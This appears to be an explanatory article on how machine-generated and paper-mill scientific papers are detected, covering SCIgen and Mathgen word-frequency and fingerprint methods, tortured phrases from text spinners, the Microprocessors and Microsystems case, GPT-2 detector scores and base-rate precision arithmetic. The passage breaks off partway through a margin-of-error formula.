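# Catching machine-generated scientific papers, and what it shows about detecting AI text

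## What counts as a machine-generated paper, and what does catching one involve?

A machine-generated scientific paper is one whose text was wholly or largely produced by software but published under people's names. The software may be a program that strings jargon together at random, a tool that rewords somebody else's article, or a language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. All three kinds of paper have appeared in real journals and conference proceedings. Since about 2012, publishers and volunteer investigators have searched for them with detectors, meaning any procedure that scores a text for signs of machine generation or fraud. They have also found a good deal of fraud in which a machine did only part of the work or none of it, so catching machine text has always overlapped with catching fake science.

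### From submission to retraction

Researchers publish by sending a manuscript to a journal or conference. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a leaflet from the STM Association, the publishers' trade body, reports that 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers came out in 2025, up from 4.4 million in 2020. Journals receive many more manuscripts than they publish. The publisher Elsevier, on its page *Rigorous standards and processes*, reports 4.2 million submissions to its journals in 2025 and 795,000 published papers.

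Software usually checks a new manuscript before a scientist reads it. The oldest of the common checks is for plagiarism. Publishers have used iThenticate, a text-matching program, since 2008 through its partnership with Crossref, a membership organisation for publishers. According to Crossref's *Similarity Check*, the program compares the manuscript with millions of published works and billions of web pages, highlights every matching passage and gives an overall similarity score. An editor then decides whether the overlap matters. The check finds only shared wording, and it does not cover manuscripts still under review, as Elsevier notes in *Plagiarism detection*, so it will not show that an author has sent the same text to several journals at once.

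Publishers have also added screens for suspicious email addresses, author identifiers, references and images. Elsevier announced in March 2026 that its integrity screen now ran at nearly 2,000 journals (*Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility*, 2026). IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, uses software to look for references invented by AI, and people still verify what it finds, according to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*.

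If the editor doesn't reject the manuscript, they ask other researchers in the field to review it. This peer review catches weak arguments much better than lies. Reviewers are unpaid and generally assume that the experiments took place. Scientists do not expect colleagues to falsify data, "and therefore do not look for signs of fraud", according to an earlier review of fraud cases quoted in *Addressing researcher fraud*. Editors have little time to look for those signs themselves. In *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*, a January 2025 investigation published by The Conversation, Jillian Goldfarb, a former editor of the journal *Fuel*, described assessing more than 50 papers a day.

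After a paper is published, readers can still write to the editor or post their doubts on PubPeer, a public forum for discussing papers. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* sets out the remedies an editor can then choose from. A correction fixes a small error that does not change the conclusions. An expression of concern warns readers of serious doubts while the evidence is still inconclusive. A retraction is a public notice that nobody should rely on the paper, and it requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that the authors misrepresented something. By early 2025 journals had retracted around 55,000 papers, for honest mistakes as well as for fraud.

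### Why people buy papers

Universities and funders use publications to decide whom to hire, promote and pay. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* that as science grew, evaluators came to rely on proxies such as citation counts and journal reputation, and that researchers and institutions then began to aim for the proxies. In Egypt, for example, The Conversation found that universities commonly pay staff large sums for international publications, and that a candidate for full professor needs at least five publications in two years. Papers in journals listed in the big commercial indexes earn extra points and escape further scrutiny.

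Under that pressure, some people pay for a paper. In a 2022–2023 survey that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write theirs, or writing for others. The question covers both mild and serious conduct, so the figure doesn't measure outright fraud alone, but it does suggest how common the trade had become in one profession.

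Publishers also have a financial incentive to accept papers. Under the open-access model, anyone can read a paper for free, and the authors pay a fee, often thousands of dollars, when a journal publishes it. The publisher earns nothing from a rejected manuscript. The fee is not supposed to influence the decision, but some publishers may pick reviewers they expect to recommend acceptance.

Paper mills serve this demand by producing manuscripts and selling authorship of them. The researcher Yagmur Ozturk looked for such offers at the conferences of one engineering society, the IEEE, and expected to find about a hundred. She and her colleagues counted nearly 4,000, as Berroir reported in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* (2026).

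### The tools, from 2005 to now

The earliest relevant tool is the grammar-based generator, a program that builds a nonsense paper by filling hand-written sentence templates at random. The best known, SCIgen, dates from 2005 and imitates computer science papers. Its papers have grammatical sentences, graphs and references, but they mean nothing, and a specialist who reads a page will notice.

Text spinners replace words in a real article with synonyms so that the copy no longer matches its source. The plagiarism check of 2008 gave copyists an obvious reason to use them. Spinners do not recognise technical terms, so they garble them into what investigators call tortured phrases. The New York Times (2025) gives the example of "bogus upside" for "false positive".

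ChatGPT, the language model that OpenAI released in November 2022, made both tricks unnecessary. A language model writes new sentences, so a plagiarism check usually has no source to match, and it gets the standard terms right. It can also invent references and results, in the same fluent prose as everything else.

Later systems produce the whole paper, including the research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, plots the data, drafts the manuscript and reviews it. In 2025 its makers at the company Sakana AI submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored just above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review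 before planned withdrawal*. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the standard was low, but this was also an early system. By October 2026 researchers were comparing whole AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problems, as in *Science or Slop?* (2026).

No tool on this list fully replaced the ones before it, and a paper mill can use any of them or have a typist fill in a template. But Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter to the journal *PNAS*, points out that the cost of producing one more fake is falling towards zero while peer review costs as much as ever.

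### Origin, soundness and responsibility

An investigator who flags a paper may be claiming that a machine wrote the text, that the experiments did not happen or do not support the conclusions, or that nobody both did the work and will answer for it. The distinction hardly mattered with SCIgen, because a SCIgen paper is machine-written, worthless as science, and submitted by someone who cannot defend a line of it. Evidence for any one of these claims settled the others. Detection methods were developed for such easy cases, and people still tend to treat the three claims as one even though the cases are no longer so easy.

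Suppose a biochemist runs a careful experiment, drafts the paper in halting English, has a language model rewrite every paragraph, checks the result line by line and tells the journal. A detector that flags the text as machine-written is correct about its origin, but the science is as good as it was before the rewrite, and the biochemist is still responsible for it.

The opposite case is a 2018 article in the *American Journal of Cancer Research* about a molecule called SNHG1. The Conversation reports that Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, of Wayne State University in Detroit, tried to build on the article, but a link it had led them to expect was not there. Zielske then noticed that two graphs, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical, and that another graph and a table shared the same data. He posted his doubts on PubPeer in 2020 and wrote to the editor, and the journal soon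 retracted the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data". The article came out four years before ChatGPT, so a person almost certainly typed it, perhaps from a template, and even a perfect detector of machine-written text would have passed it.

A paper can also be sound but list an author who can't take responsibility for it. In August 2026 the computer scientist Richard Fateman got an unsolicited email offering him co-authorship of articles bound for prestigious journals, as Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) describes. Had he accepted, his name would have appeared on work he had no part in. Journals treat this as a serious fault in itself. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets standards for journals, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. COPE now advises retraction where a journal cannot verify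 who wrote a paper, and it lists undisclosed use of AI as a form of misrepresentation, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports. A journal can retract a paper on either ground without showing that any of its results are wrong.

### How often a detector errs

Any count of a detector's mistakes depends on which of these faults makes a paper "fake". Once that is settled, four quantities describe how the detector performs. Recall is the share of fake papers that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of fakes among all the papers screened. Precision is the share of flagged papers that really are fake, and for an editor with a flagged manuscript on the desk it is the number that counts. Precision follows from the other three:

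precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all screened papers that the detector flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share it flags by mistake.

*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* estimated that 75 out of every million papers in computing and information science were SCIgen papers. At that rate, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 74 of the 75 fakes in a million papers, but it would also flag about 10,000 genuine ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged papers would be fake. Anyone who took the share of flagged papers as the share of fakes would overestimate the problem more than a hundredfold.

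The same detector does far better where fakes are common. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, cited by The Conversation, found that between 2% and 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal. The table shows how the detector would perform on a million papers at those two rates, the SCIgen rate and 10%.

| Base rate | Fake papers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
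|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per million | 75 | 74 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 46% | 460,000 | 455,400 | 5,400 | 99% |

A detector for something as rare as SCIgen papers therefore needs a very low false positive rate. The SCIgen detector in the prevalence study had a precision of 83.6%. At 75 fakes per million papers, that means at most about 15 false flags per million, compared with 10,000 for the detector in the table. Publishers who screen for paper mills have a milder version of the same problem. The STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share, handles about 125,000 papers a month and detects an estimated 1,000 suspect ones, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. At that volume, a false positive rate of 1% would produce more than 1,200 false flags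 a month.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the false positive rate is less certain than it looks. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles. It caught 87% of the paper-mill articles in both of their tests, but wrongly flagged 12 of 275 genuine papers in one (4.4%) and 27 of 3,100 in the other (0.9%). Assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from mills, they estimate a precision of about 0.7, which matches the higher error rate and means that about three in ten flagged papers would be genuine. The lower error rate gives a precision of about 0.92, which means that fewer than one in ten would be.

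Even the higher rate may overstate how well the classifier works. The "genuine" papers came mostly from elite journals and from countries with few or no known paper-mill retractions, and an ordinary honest paper from a busy hospital may look more like a paper mill's product than those do. Three journals already use the classifier to screen cancer manuscripts. Their editors examine flagged manuscripts more closely and never reject one based on the flag alone.

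## How were papers from SCIgen and other grammar-based generators caught?

SCIgen papers are so rare that a detector for them must raise almost no false alarms to be useful. Investigators still caught hundreds of them with two simple methods, counting words and searching for stock phrases. Both methods work because SCIgen and similar generators draw on a limited set of phrases that people wrote by hand, so the programs repeat themselves far more than a scientist does.

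### How a grammar produces a paper

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences. Each rule replaces a placeholder with words, more placeholders, or both. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one placeholder add up to 1. The program starts with a single placeholder and replaces placeholders until only words remain. It picks each replacement at random, without considering the surrounding words, so the result is grammatical nonsense.

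Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, give a small example that imitates Winston Churchill's speech about fighting on the beaches:

| Placeholder | Replacement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SPEECH | CLAUSE, then a full stop | 1 |
| CLAUSE | we shall VERB in the PLACE | 1/4 |
| CLAUSE | we shall VERB in the PLACE, CLAUSE | 1/2 |
| CLAUSE | we shall VERB in the PLACE and in the PLACE, CLAUSE | 1/4 |
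| VERB | one of six words, such as "fight", "dance" or "dig" | 1/6 each |
| PLACE | one of six words, such as "seas", "streets" or "hills" | 1/6 each |

To produce the speech "We shall fight in the hills", the program has to choose the shortest clause (probability 1/4), then "fight" (1/6), then "hills" (1/6), so the probability of that speech is 1/144. Three times out of four the program picks a rule that adds another clause, so a speech has four clauses on average and can run much longer. But no speech will ever contain more than 17 different words, and every clause will begin with "we shall".

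SCIgen works the same way with a much larger grammar. One of its opening templates is "The SCI_ACT is a SCI_ADJ SCI_PROBLEM", where the capitals mark placeholders for an activity, an adjective and a word for a problem. In 2021 a reader on PubPeer picked out a line from an IEEE conference paper that fits this template exactly: "The refinement of extreme programming is an unfortunate challenge." Retraction Watch's *These shit comments* (2021) reports that the paper's corresponding author denied using SCIgen. A SCIgen paper always follows roughly the same outline, from the abstract through related work, model and evaluation to a bibliography, and includes random graphs and tables.

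Nate Eldredge adapted SCIgen to mathematics in 2012. In *Mathgen*, he explains that the program fills the blanks in a basic template with elements that may contain blanks of their own, until it has a complete paper with theorems and proofs. He says Mathgen has only a handful of sentence templates, but its style is not far from that of many published papers, because mathematicians also rely on stock phrases. SCIgen also has a physics version, called scigen-physics or Physgen.

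### From hoax to fraud

Three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote SCIgen in a week or two in 2005. Conferences with loose standards were flooding researchers with invitations, and the students wanted to show that these conferences would take anything. One of them, WMSCI, accepted their paper "Rooter" without review, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, and withdrew the invitation once the hoax became public. The home page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, states the program's aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". The students made the code freely available online, and ten years later the site still had 600,000 page views a year.

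In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to show how easy it was to fake a scientific reputation. He invented a researcher called Ike Antkare (which sounds like "I can't care") and generated about a hundred papers under that name, each citing all the others. He also added a document that cited real papers, which connected the set to work already listed in Google Scholar. Google Scholar then counted the fake citations. Antkare's h-index reached 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a reprint of a *Nature* report from February 2014. Labbé (2018), in *Trends in Gaming Indicators*, recalls that this ranked Antkare 21st among the world's most highly cited scientists, 15 places above Einstein.

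Other people had already begun submitting SCIgen papers without planning to reveal that they were fake. Four of the 150 papers at one 2009 conference came from SCIgen. Some of the conferences that published such papers claimed acceptance rates as low as 28%. Labbé cites an investigation by the journalist Shuyang Chen, who concluded that academics published the papers mainly to meet quotas set by the Chinese administration. Some of the listed authors may not have been involved. One told *Nature* that he first learned of the paper when the conference organisers notified his university.

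*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* documents that some SCIgen papers had been edited to cite genuine work, which raises the citation count of whoever wrote that work. The 2021 IEEE paper, for instance, cited its own authors heavily.

By 2024, sellers of citations no longer needed a conference. Richardson (2024), in *Engineering the world’s highest cited cat, Larry*, traced a business whose clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each. Someone generated papers with Mathgen, inserted references to the client's work, uploaded the files to the networking site ResearchGate and waited for Google Scholar to index them. Some of the papers listed Pythagoras or Galileo as the author. Richardson and another investigator, Nick Wise, did the same for a cat called Larry. In about an hour, they generated twelve papers under Larry's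 name and twelve more that cited them, which gave Larry 132 citations and an h-index of 11. Google Scholar deleted the cat's papers a week later but left the seller's in place.

The same trade has since switched to language models. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes 15 fake preprints that all cited one 2025 conference paper. The preprints appear to be earlier articles reworded by a language model.

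### Measuring the distance between two texts

Labbé's detector ignores meaning. It extracts the plain text from a paper, which removes the figures and formulas, and counts how often each word occurs. It then compares those counts with the counts from another text. For two texts A and B of equal length, the inter-textual distance is:

distance(A, B) = Σ |F_A(i) − F_B(i)| / (N_A + N_B)

F_A(i) is the number of times word i occurs in A, N_A is the total number of words in A, and the sum runs over every word in either text. The distance is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. At a distance of 0.4, the texts share 60% of their words, counting repeats and ignoring word order.

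If B is longer than A, most of its word counts will be higher even if the two texts use words in the same proportions. The method corrects for this by multiplying every count in B by N_A / N_B, which scales B down to the length of A. Both lengths in the denominator then equal N_A.

Suppose A is "We shall fight in the hills" and B is "We shall dig in the seas, we shall dance in the hills". A has 6 words and B has 12, so the counts in B have to be halved:

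| Word | Count in A | Count in B | B after halving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we, shall, in, the (each) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hills | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dig, seas, dance (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 3, and 3 / (6 + 6) gives a distance of 0.25. Without the correction, the distance would be 8/18, or 0.44, largely because B is longer.

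A clustering program then groups a collection of texts by these distances. It joins the two closest texts into a group, calculates the average distance from that group to each of the other texts, joins the next closest pair, and continues until all the texts are in one group. The result is a tree in which similar texts share a branch.

When Labbé and colleagues did this, the papers from each generator formed their own branch, separate from the real computer science papers. The average distance between SCIgen papers and real ones was 0.62, well outside the usual range for texts of the same period and genre by different authors. A batch of SCIgen papers looked like the work of one author always writing about the same subject.

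Simpler measurements show why. Labbé and colleagues counted the different words in stretches of 10,000 words, and they also measured the sentences:

| Texts | Different words per 10,000 | Mean sentence length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Real computer science | 2,178 | 17.3 |
| SCIgen | 1,539 | 13.7 |
| scigen-physics | 1,433 | 11.6 |
| Mathgen | 1,254 | 9.0 |

SCIgen uses about three different words for every four that a computer scientist uses. Its sentences also vary too little in length. Scientists write many short sentences and some very long ones, and half of the text in the real papers is in sentences of more than 23 words. In the SCIgen papers, that halfway point is below 17 words. The comparison is less reliable for Mathgen and the physics program because Labbé and colleagues had no real mathematics or physics papers to compare them with, so some of the gap may come from the field rather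 than the generator.

The test sets were tiny, with 12 SCIgen papers, 12 real ones, 12 from the physics program and 11 from Mathgen. Even if the method flagged none of the 12 real papers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. SCIgen papers are so rare that a search for them needs a rate thousands of times lower, which the experiment could not establish. The method was usable because the gap between generated and real papers was large, and because anyone who knows the field can confirm a match by reading a few lines.

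Everyday screening doesn't require drawing the tree. Labbé set up a website that measured the distance from a submitted paper to each paper in a collection of known SCIgen output and flagged the submission if the nearest one was too close. Publishers soon began to use it heavily. The method is less reliable for papers that are only partly nonsense, because the genuine passages bring their word counts closer to normal. IEEE published a mixture of SCIgen and ordinary text in the proceedings of an August 2014 conference and sold the paper until retracting it in March 2016.

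Several other researchers built detectors, and their results depended heavily on which features they used. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010), in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, relied largely on a paper's references, title and keywords. According to Labbé, their method missed the Ike Antkare papers because their reference lists were so peculiar. Amancio (2015), in *Comparing the topological properties of real and artificially generated scientific manuscripts*, treated each text as a network of linked words and told SCIgen papers from real ones with at least 89% accuracy. That is respectable in a laboratory test but far too low for screening the literature, where almost every paper is genuine.

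### The withdrawals of 2014 and the filters that followed

Labbé searched published conference proceedings for SCIgen papers and told IEEE about 85 of them shortly before his method appeared in print in 2012. IEEE removed them and announced that it had refined its processes. In December 2013 he reported another batch. By February 2014, when *Nature* broke the story, he had found fakes in more than 30 sets of proceedings from 2008 to 2013, and the publishers were withdrawing more than 120 papers, over 100 from IEEE and 16 from Springer.

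Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed, which made the acceptances harder to explain. IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to review submissions, and it gave no explanation on the web pages of the papers it had just removed. All the papers had appeared in collections that libraries pay for. Labbé saw little evidence that open-access publishers reviewed less strictly.

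arXiv, a free repository where scientists post papers without peer review, did much better than the two publishers. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, had set up an automatic test that looks at the most common words in each submission, such as "the", "of" and "and". People use these words in fairly steady proportions without thinking about it. In a SCIgen paper many of them come from the fixed parts of the templates, so the proportions are off whatever jargon fills the blanks. Labbé wrote in 2018 that nobody had reported a single SCIgen paper accepted by arXiv. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, knew of one. A cheap test on every submission had kept out what paid-for peer review let through.

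Springer responded to the embarrassment by funding Tien Nguyen, a doctoral student in Labbé's group, who developed the program SciDetect. It compares a manuscript with a collection of fake papers from SCIgen, Mathgen and Physgen. It can flag all or part of a document, which helps with papers that mix generated and human-written text. The user sets how close a match must be to be flagged. Springer built SciDetect into its production process and released it for free in March 2015, as *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015) announced.

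Fakes kept getting through at other publishers. In February 2021 IOP Publishing said it was retracting five papers from a conference series on earth and environmental science, among them "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element". Some came from SCIgen and others from Mathgen, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence that they were computer-generated* (2021). The papers dated from 2018 to 2020. A free program that recognised both generators had existed for about three years when the earliest came out, so the obstacle was no longer technical, but somebody still had to run the program. An outside whistleblower alerted the publisher to the papers.

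### Searching for the templates

Labbé could not download everything in the subscription databases, so he never knew how many generated papers he had missed. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, worked with him on a way to search papers without downloading them. They read through SCIgen's grammar and picked out fixed passages that scientists almost never write. Then they submitted these fingerprints as queries to Dimensions, an academic search engine that covers the text of papers from many publishers, and people checked the matches.

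Problematic Preprint Screener publishes its current list of fingerprints as *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, which had 257 entries for SCIgen in mid-2026. Searching for "This may or may not actually hold in reality" retrieves 109 papers, and "Motorola bag telephone" retrieves 40. Many entries are two or more fragments separated by a gap where SCIgen inserts something random. One query finds papers that contain both "the results come from only" and "trial runs, and were not reproducible", with any number between them.

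Fingerprints work less well when the generator uses ordinary phrases. Mathgen writes "This is trivial", "This is simple" and "This is clear", but so do mathematicians. The list therefore has 5,737 entries for Mathgen, mostly combinations of three phrases that would rarely appear together by chance. The entries for the Dada Engine, which produces mock-postmodern prose, include "the Great White Brotherhood", which has 89 matches. The phrase is also a real term in the history of esoteric religion, so many of those papers are probably genuine.

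In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021), Cabanac and Labbé studied 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Their search for known phrases had a precision of 83.6%, so about one match in six was a false alarm and a person had to check each one. Their estimate of 75 SCIgen papers per million may be too low, because the search can't find a paper whose author has edited those phrases out, and precision doesn't measure how many papers were missed.

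Publishers had dealt with only 19% of the 243 papers, formally retracting 12 and silently removing 34. The other 197 were still online with no warning seven years after the scandal of 2014, and some were still for sale. Silently removing a paper is better than nothing, but it gives anyone who has already cited the paper no way to learn what was wrong with it. According to Cabanac, ACM, IEEE and Springer retracted papers within a few months of the study's publication.

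Cabanac then ran the search daily and posted the matches on a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) gives the totals for October 2021: 264 papers with SCIgen text, 11 with Mathgen text and 4 with text from a program that generates grant proposals.

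The fingerprints are precise, but each works on only one generator. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy noted in 2010 that a detector built on SCIgen's quirks would be almost trivial to write but would have very little use beyond SCIgen. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text in Academic Publications* (2022) makes the same criticism of the fingerprint search, which can find only papers that a grammar produced. A new hand-written grammar is a minor problem, because someone can read it and add its phrases to the list, but this is not possible for a generator with no written phrases.

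### A generator that learned from human text

At the time of the 2014 withdrawals, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Academic Paper Spam* that "the advantage goes to the detector" (Schneier, 2014). Labbé and colleagues had a result from Markov chains, a much older kind of generator, that suggested the opposite.

A Markov chain program counts which words follow which in a collection of human text, then uses the counts as probabilities, so nobody has to write templates. Labbé and colleagues illustrate this with Tony Blair's speeches, in which "majority of" appears 246 times and is followed by "people" 69 times. A chain that chooses each word based on the previous two will therefore continue "majority of" with "people" 28% of the time (69/246). After adding a word, it repeats the step with the two most recent words.

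Researchers took two texts from a Markov chain trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses from 2009 to 2013 and ran them through the clustering program used on the SCIgen papers. One begins "God bless the mission at war and faith in america's open to things". Any reader can tell that something is wrong, but the program put both texts on the same branch as Obama's five real speeches.

Labbé and colleagues then tried ROUGE, a family of measures of how many words and word sequences two texts share. It separated the SCIgen papers from the real ones very well, but it could not pick out the imitation Obama speeches either, even with a version that matches long sequences of words in the same order.

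They were not surprised, since the chain's vocabulary came from the real speeches. A program that picks words as often as Obama did will match his word counts, and the detector used only word counts. The evidence is thin, with only two generated texts, and the test favored the generator because it compared them with the same speeches the generator had learned from. But the reason for the failure does not depend on the sample. SCIgen's papers were detectable because its hand-written templates produced a small vocabulary and uniform sentences. A program that takes its word frequencies from human writing does not produce those patterns.

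Labbé and colleagues suggested that future detectors should check whether words make sense in context and whether sentences follow real syntax. These checks would have caught the Markov chain, whose output is often ungrammatical. They would not help against a program that learned from human text and also got the grammar right, and a hurried reviewer would be no more likely to catch it.

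## How did odd synonyms expose machine-paraphrased papers?

A text spinner rewrites an existing article instead of filling in templates, so its output has none of the stock phrases that gave SCIgen away. Investigators caught spun papers because a spinner replaces one word at a time, which garbles the many scientific terms that are two or three words long.

### From "random forest" to "arbitrary timberland"

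A random forest is a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Paraphrasing software replaces each word of the term separately with a synonym from a thesaurus, so "random" becomes "arbitrary" or "irregular", and "forest" becomes "timberland" or "backwoods". These synonyms work in everyday English, but no machine learning method is called "arbitrary timberland".

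In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) traced many such substitutions to Spinbot, a website that has offered free rewriting since at least 2011 and takes up to 10,000 characters at a time. They entered "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" several times. One run returned the sentence unchanged, and another returned "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals". When they entered correct scientific terms, Spinbot produced the garbled versions they had already found in print.

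Even light spinning can defeat a plagiarism check. Suppose a checker looks for any four consecutive words that two texts share, and the original reads "Random forest gave the best accuracy on big data". A spinner might return "Arbitrary timberland gave the best exactness on enormous data". It has changed only four of the nine words, but the longest unchanged run is three words, "gave the best", so the checker finds nothing.

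A 2021 paper on logistics contains an apparently machine-paraphrased copy of an abstract about Turkish tweets. The original compared tweets about particular industries with "general tweets", which the copy calls "the overall mumble". The accuracy figures stayed the same, so 84.02% for football became 84.02 percent for soccer. Elsewhere in the paper, CNN, short for convolutional neural network, became "Cable News Network", and the delivery company UPS became an "Uninterruptible Power Supply".

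Tortured phrases are easier to spot than the copying they hide, because a reader can recognise them without seeing the original. A plagiarism checker finds a copied passage only if the original is in its database, and even then the overlap may be innocent, since researchers often describe standard methods in the same words. Spinbot's customers also draw on the same stock of synonyms, so a phrase found in one paper tends to appear in others by unrelated authors, and a single search can find them.

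Poor English is an unlikely explanation. Besançon (2025) points out in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts* that researchers who write awkward English still tend to know the standard terms of their field. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* lists other defences from authors. Some reply that the phrases "already exist in the scientific literature", which is true because they appear in other people's spun papers. Others come close to admitting the practice by saying that replacing words helps in "avoiding unintentional plagiarism".

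A tortured phrase is evidence only about the passage it appears in. It shows that software probably reworded that passage, but a reader would need to find the source to know who wrote the original, and would need other evidence to know whether the experiments took place.

### The papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*

Cabanac and his co-authors found their first tortured phrases by chance, then found more in the same papers. On 25 May 2021 they searched the Dimensions database for 30 phrases. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, had more matching papers than any other publication. They collected the 1,078 full-length articles in its volumes from February 2018 to June 2021 and compared the dates the journal received and accepted each one.

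| Volumes | Articles | Median days to acceptance | Mean days to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 579 | 161 | 202 |
| Early 2020 only | 174 | 108 | 148 |
| Early 2021 | 499 | 25 | 42 |

The journal was publishing almost three times as many articles as a year earlier and typically accepting them in under a month. Of the 404 articles it accepted in less than 30 days, 394 had authors based in mainland China, compared with 58 of the 615 that took more than 40 days.

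Many of the journal's articles were also submitted, revised and accepted at nearly the same times. Cabanac and colleagues defined a block as a set of papers whose submission, revision and acceptance dates each fell within the same two days. They found 111 blocks of ten or more papers, some of them overlapping. One block had 30 papers, submitted around 22 November 2020, revised around 9 December and accepted around 14 December. Of these, 26 were spread across three special issues and four were regular articles. Batch processing by an overworked editor would not explain why 30 sets of authors finished their revisions at almost the same time.

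Dates and phrases only raised suspicion, so the three investigators read individual papers. A paper on nursing after heart valve replacement contained a circuit diagram and its description from an article about a water leak detector in an electronics magazine. A paper on infant pancreatitis and another on sports injuries used the same figure, cropped from a 2008 doctoral thesis, with a Spanish label still on it. A paper on landscape planning referred to a "Theorem 1.2" that did not exist, and its author listed calligraphy and fine arts as their research interests.

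The references were also unreliable. A paper on blockchain finance cited works that the investigators could not identify, with links that were broken or led to unrelated articles. One entry lists the authors as W. Melody, W. Tune and W. Song. It looks more like a real reference by several people called Song, which somebody ran through the spinner with the rest of the text, than an invented one. A football simulation paper cited references 16 and 17, but its list had only 15 entries.

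In mid-June 2021, none of the 1,078 articles had a comment on PubPeer, a site where readers publicly discuss published papers. Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable papers. By 12 July, Elsevier had issued expressions of concern for six special issues.

### What OpenAI's detector measured

When they wrote the study, Cabanac and colleagues suspected that language models had written the papers or translated them badly. To test this, they used a detector that OpenAI had released with GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The detector, itself built on a language model, gives a passage a score from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that a machine generated the text. OpenAI had reported about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's output, but Cabanac and colleagues could find no figures for precision or recall.

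The investigators ran the detector on five control groups and on the abstracts of 389 articles from the journal's early 2021 volumes, all accepted in under 30 days. The SIAM journals in the table belong to a respected applied mathematics society, and the investigators chose abstracts on similar topics.

| Abstracts | Number | Scored 0.9 or more | Scored below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect articles | 389 | 81% | 8.5% |
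| Same journal, earlier volumes, slower acceptance | 50 | 16% | 78% |
| SIAM journals | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| The same SIAM abstracts, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% | 56% |
| A Chinese journal, translated into English | 50 | 36% | 28% |
| Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3% | 89.9% |

The gap between 81% and 3% does not prove that a language model wrote the suspect papers, because translation alone can raise an abstract's score. None of the SIAM abstracts scored 0.9 or more in the original, but 20% did after Google Translate had put them into Chinese and back, although GPT-2 had no part in either version. Of the abstracts originally written in Chinese, 36% scored 0.9 or more. Nearly all the quickly accepted papers had authors in China, so honest use of a translator could account for some of their high scores.

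Spinning also raised the score. The description of the water leak detector scored 0.04 in the magazine and 0.88 in the heart valve paper. But the text detector missed some obvious cases, including a garbled passage about robot football that contained the phrase "dark coherent regulators" and scored 0.015. It seems to have responded to some quality that text often has after any kind of software has reworked it, so a high score could not show whether an author had plagiarized or had only used translation software.

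Translation alone probably does not explain the whole 81%, though. Cabanac and colleagues calculated a margin of error for each group, which depends on the number of abstracts, N:

margin = √( ln(2/α) / 2N )

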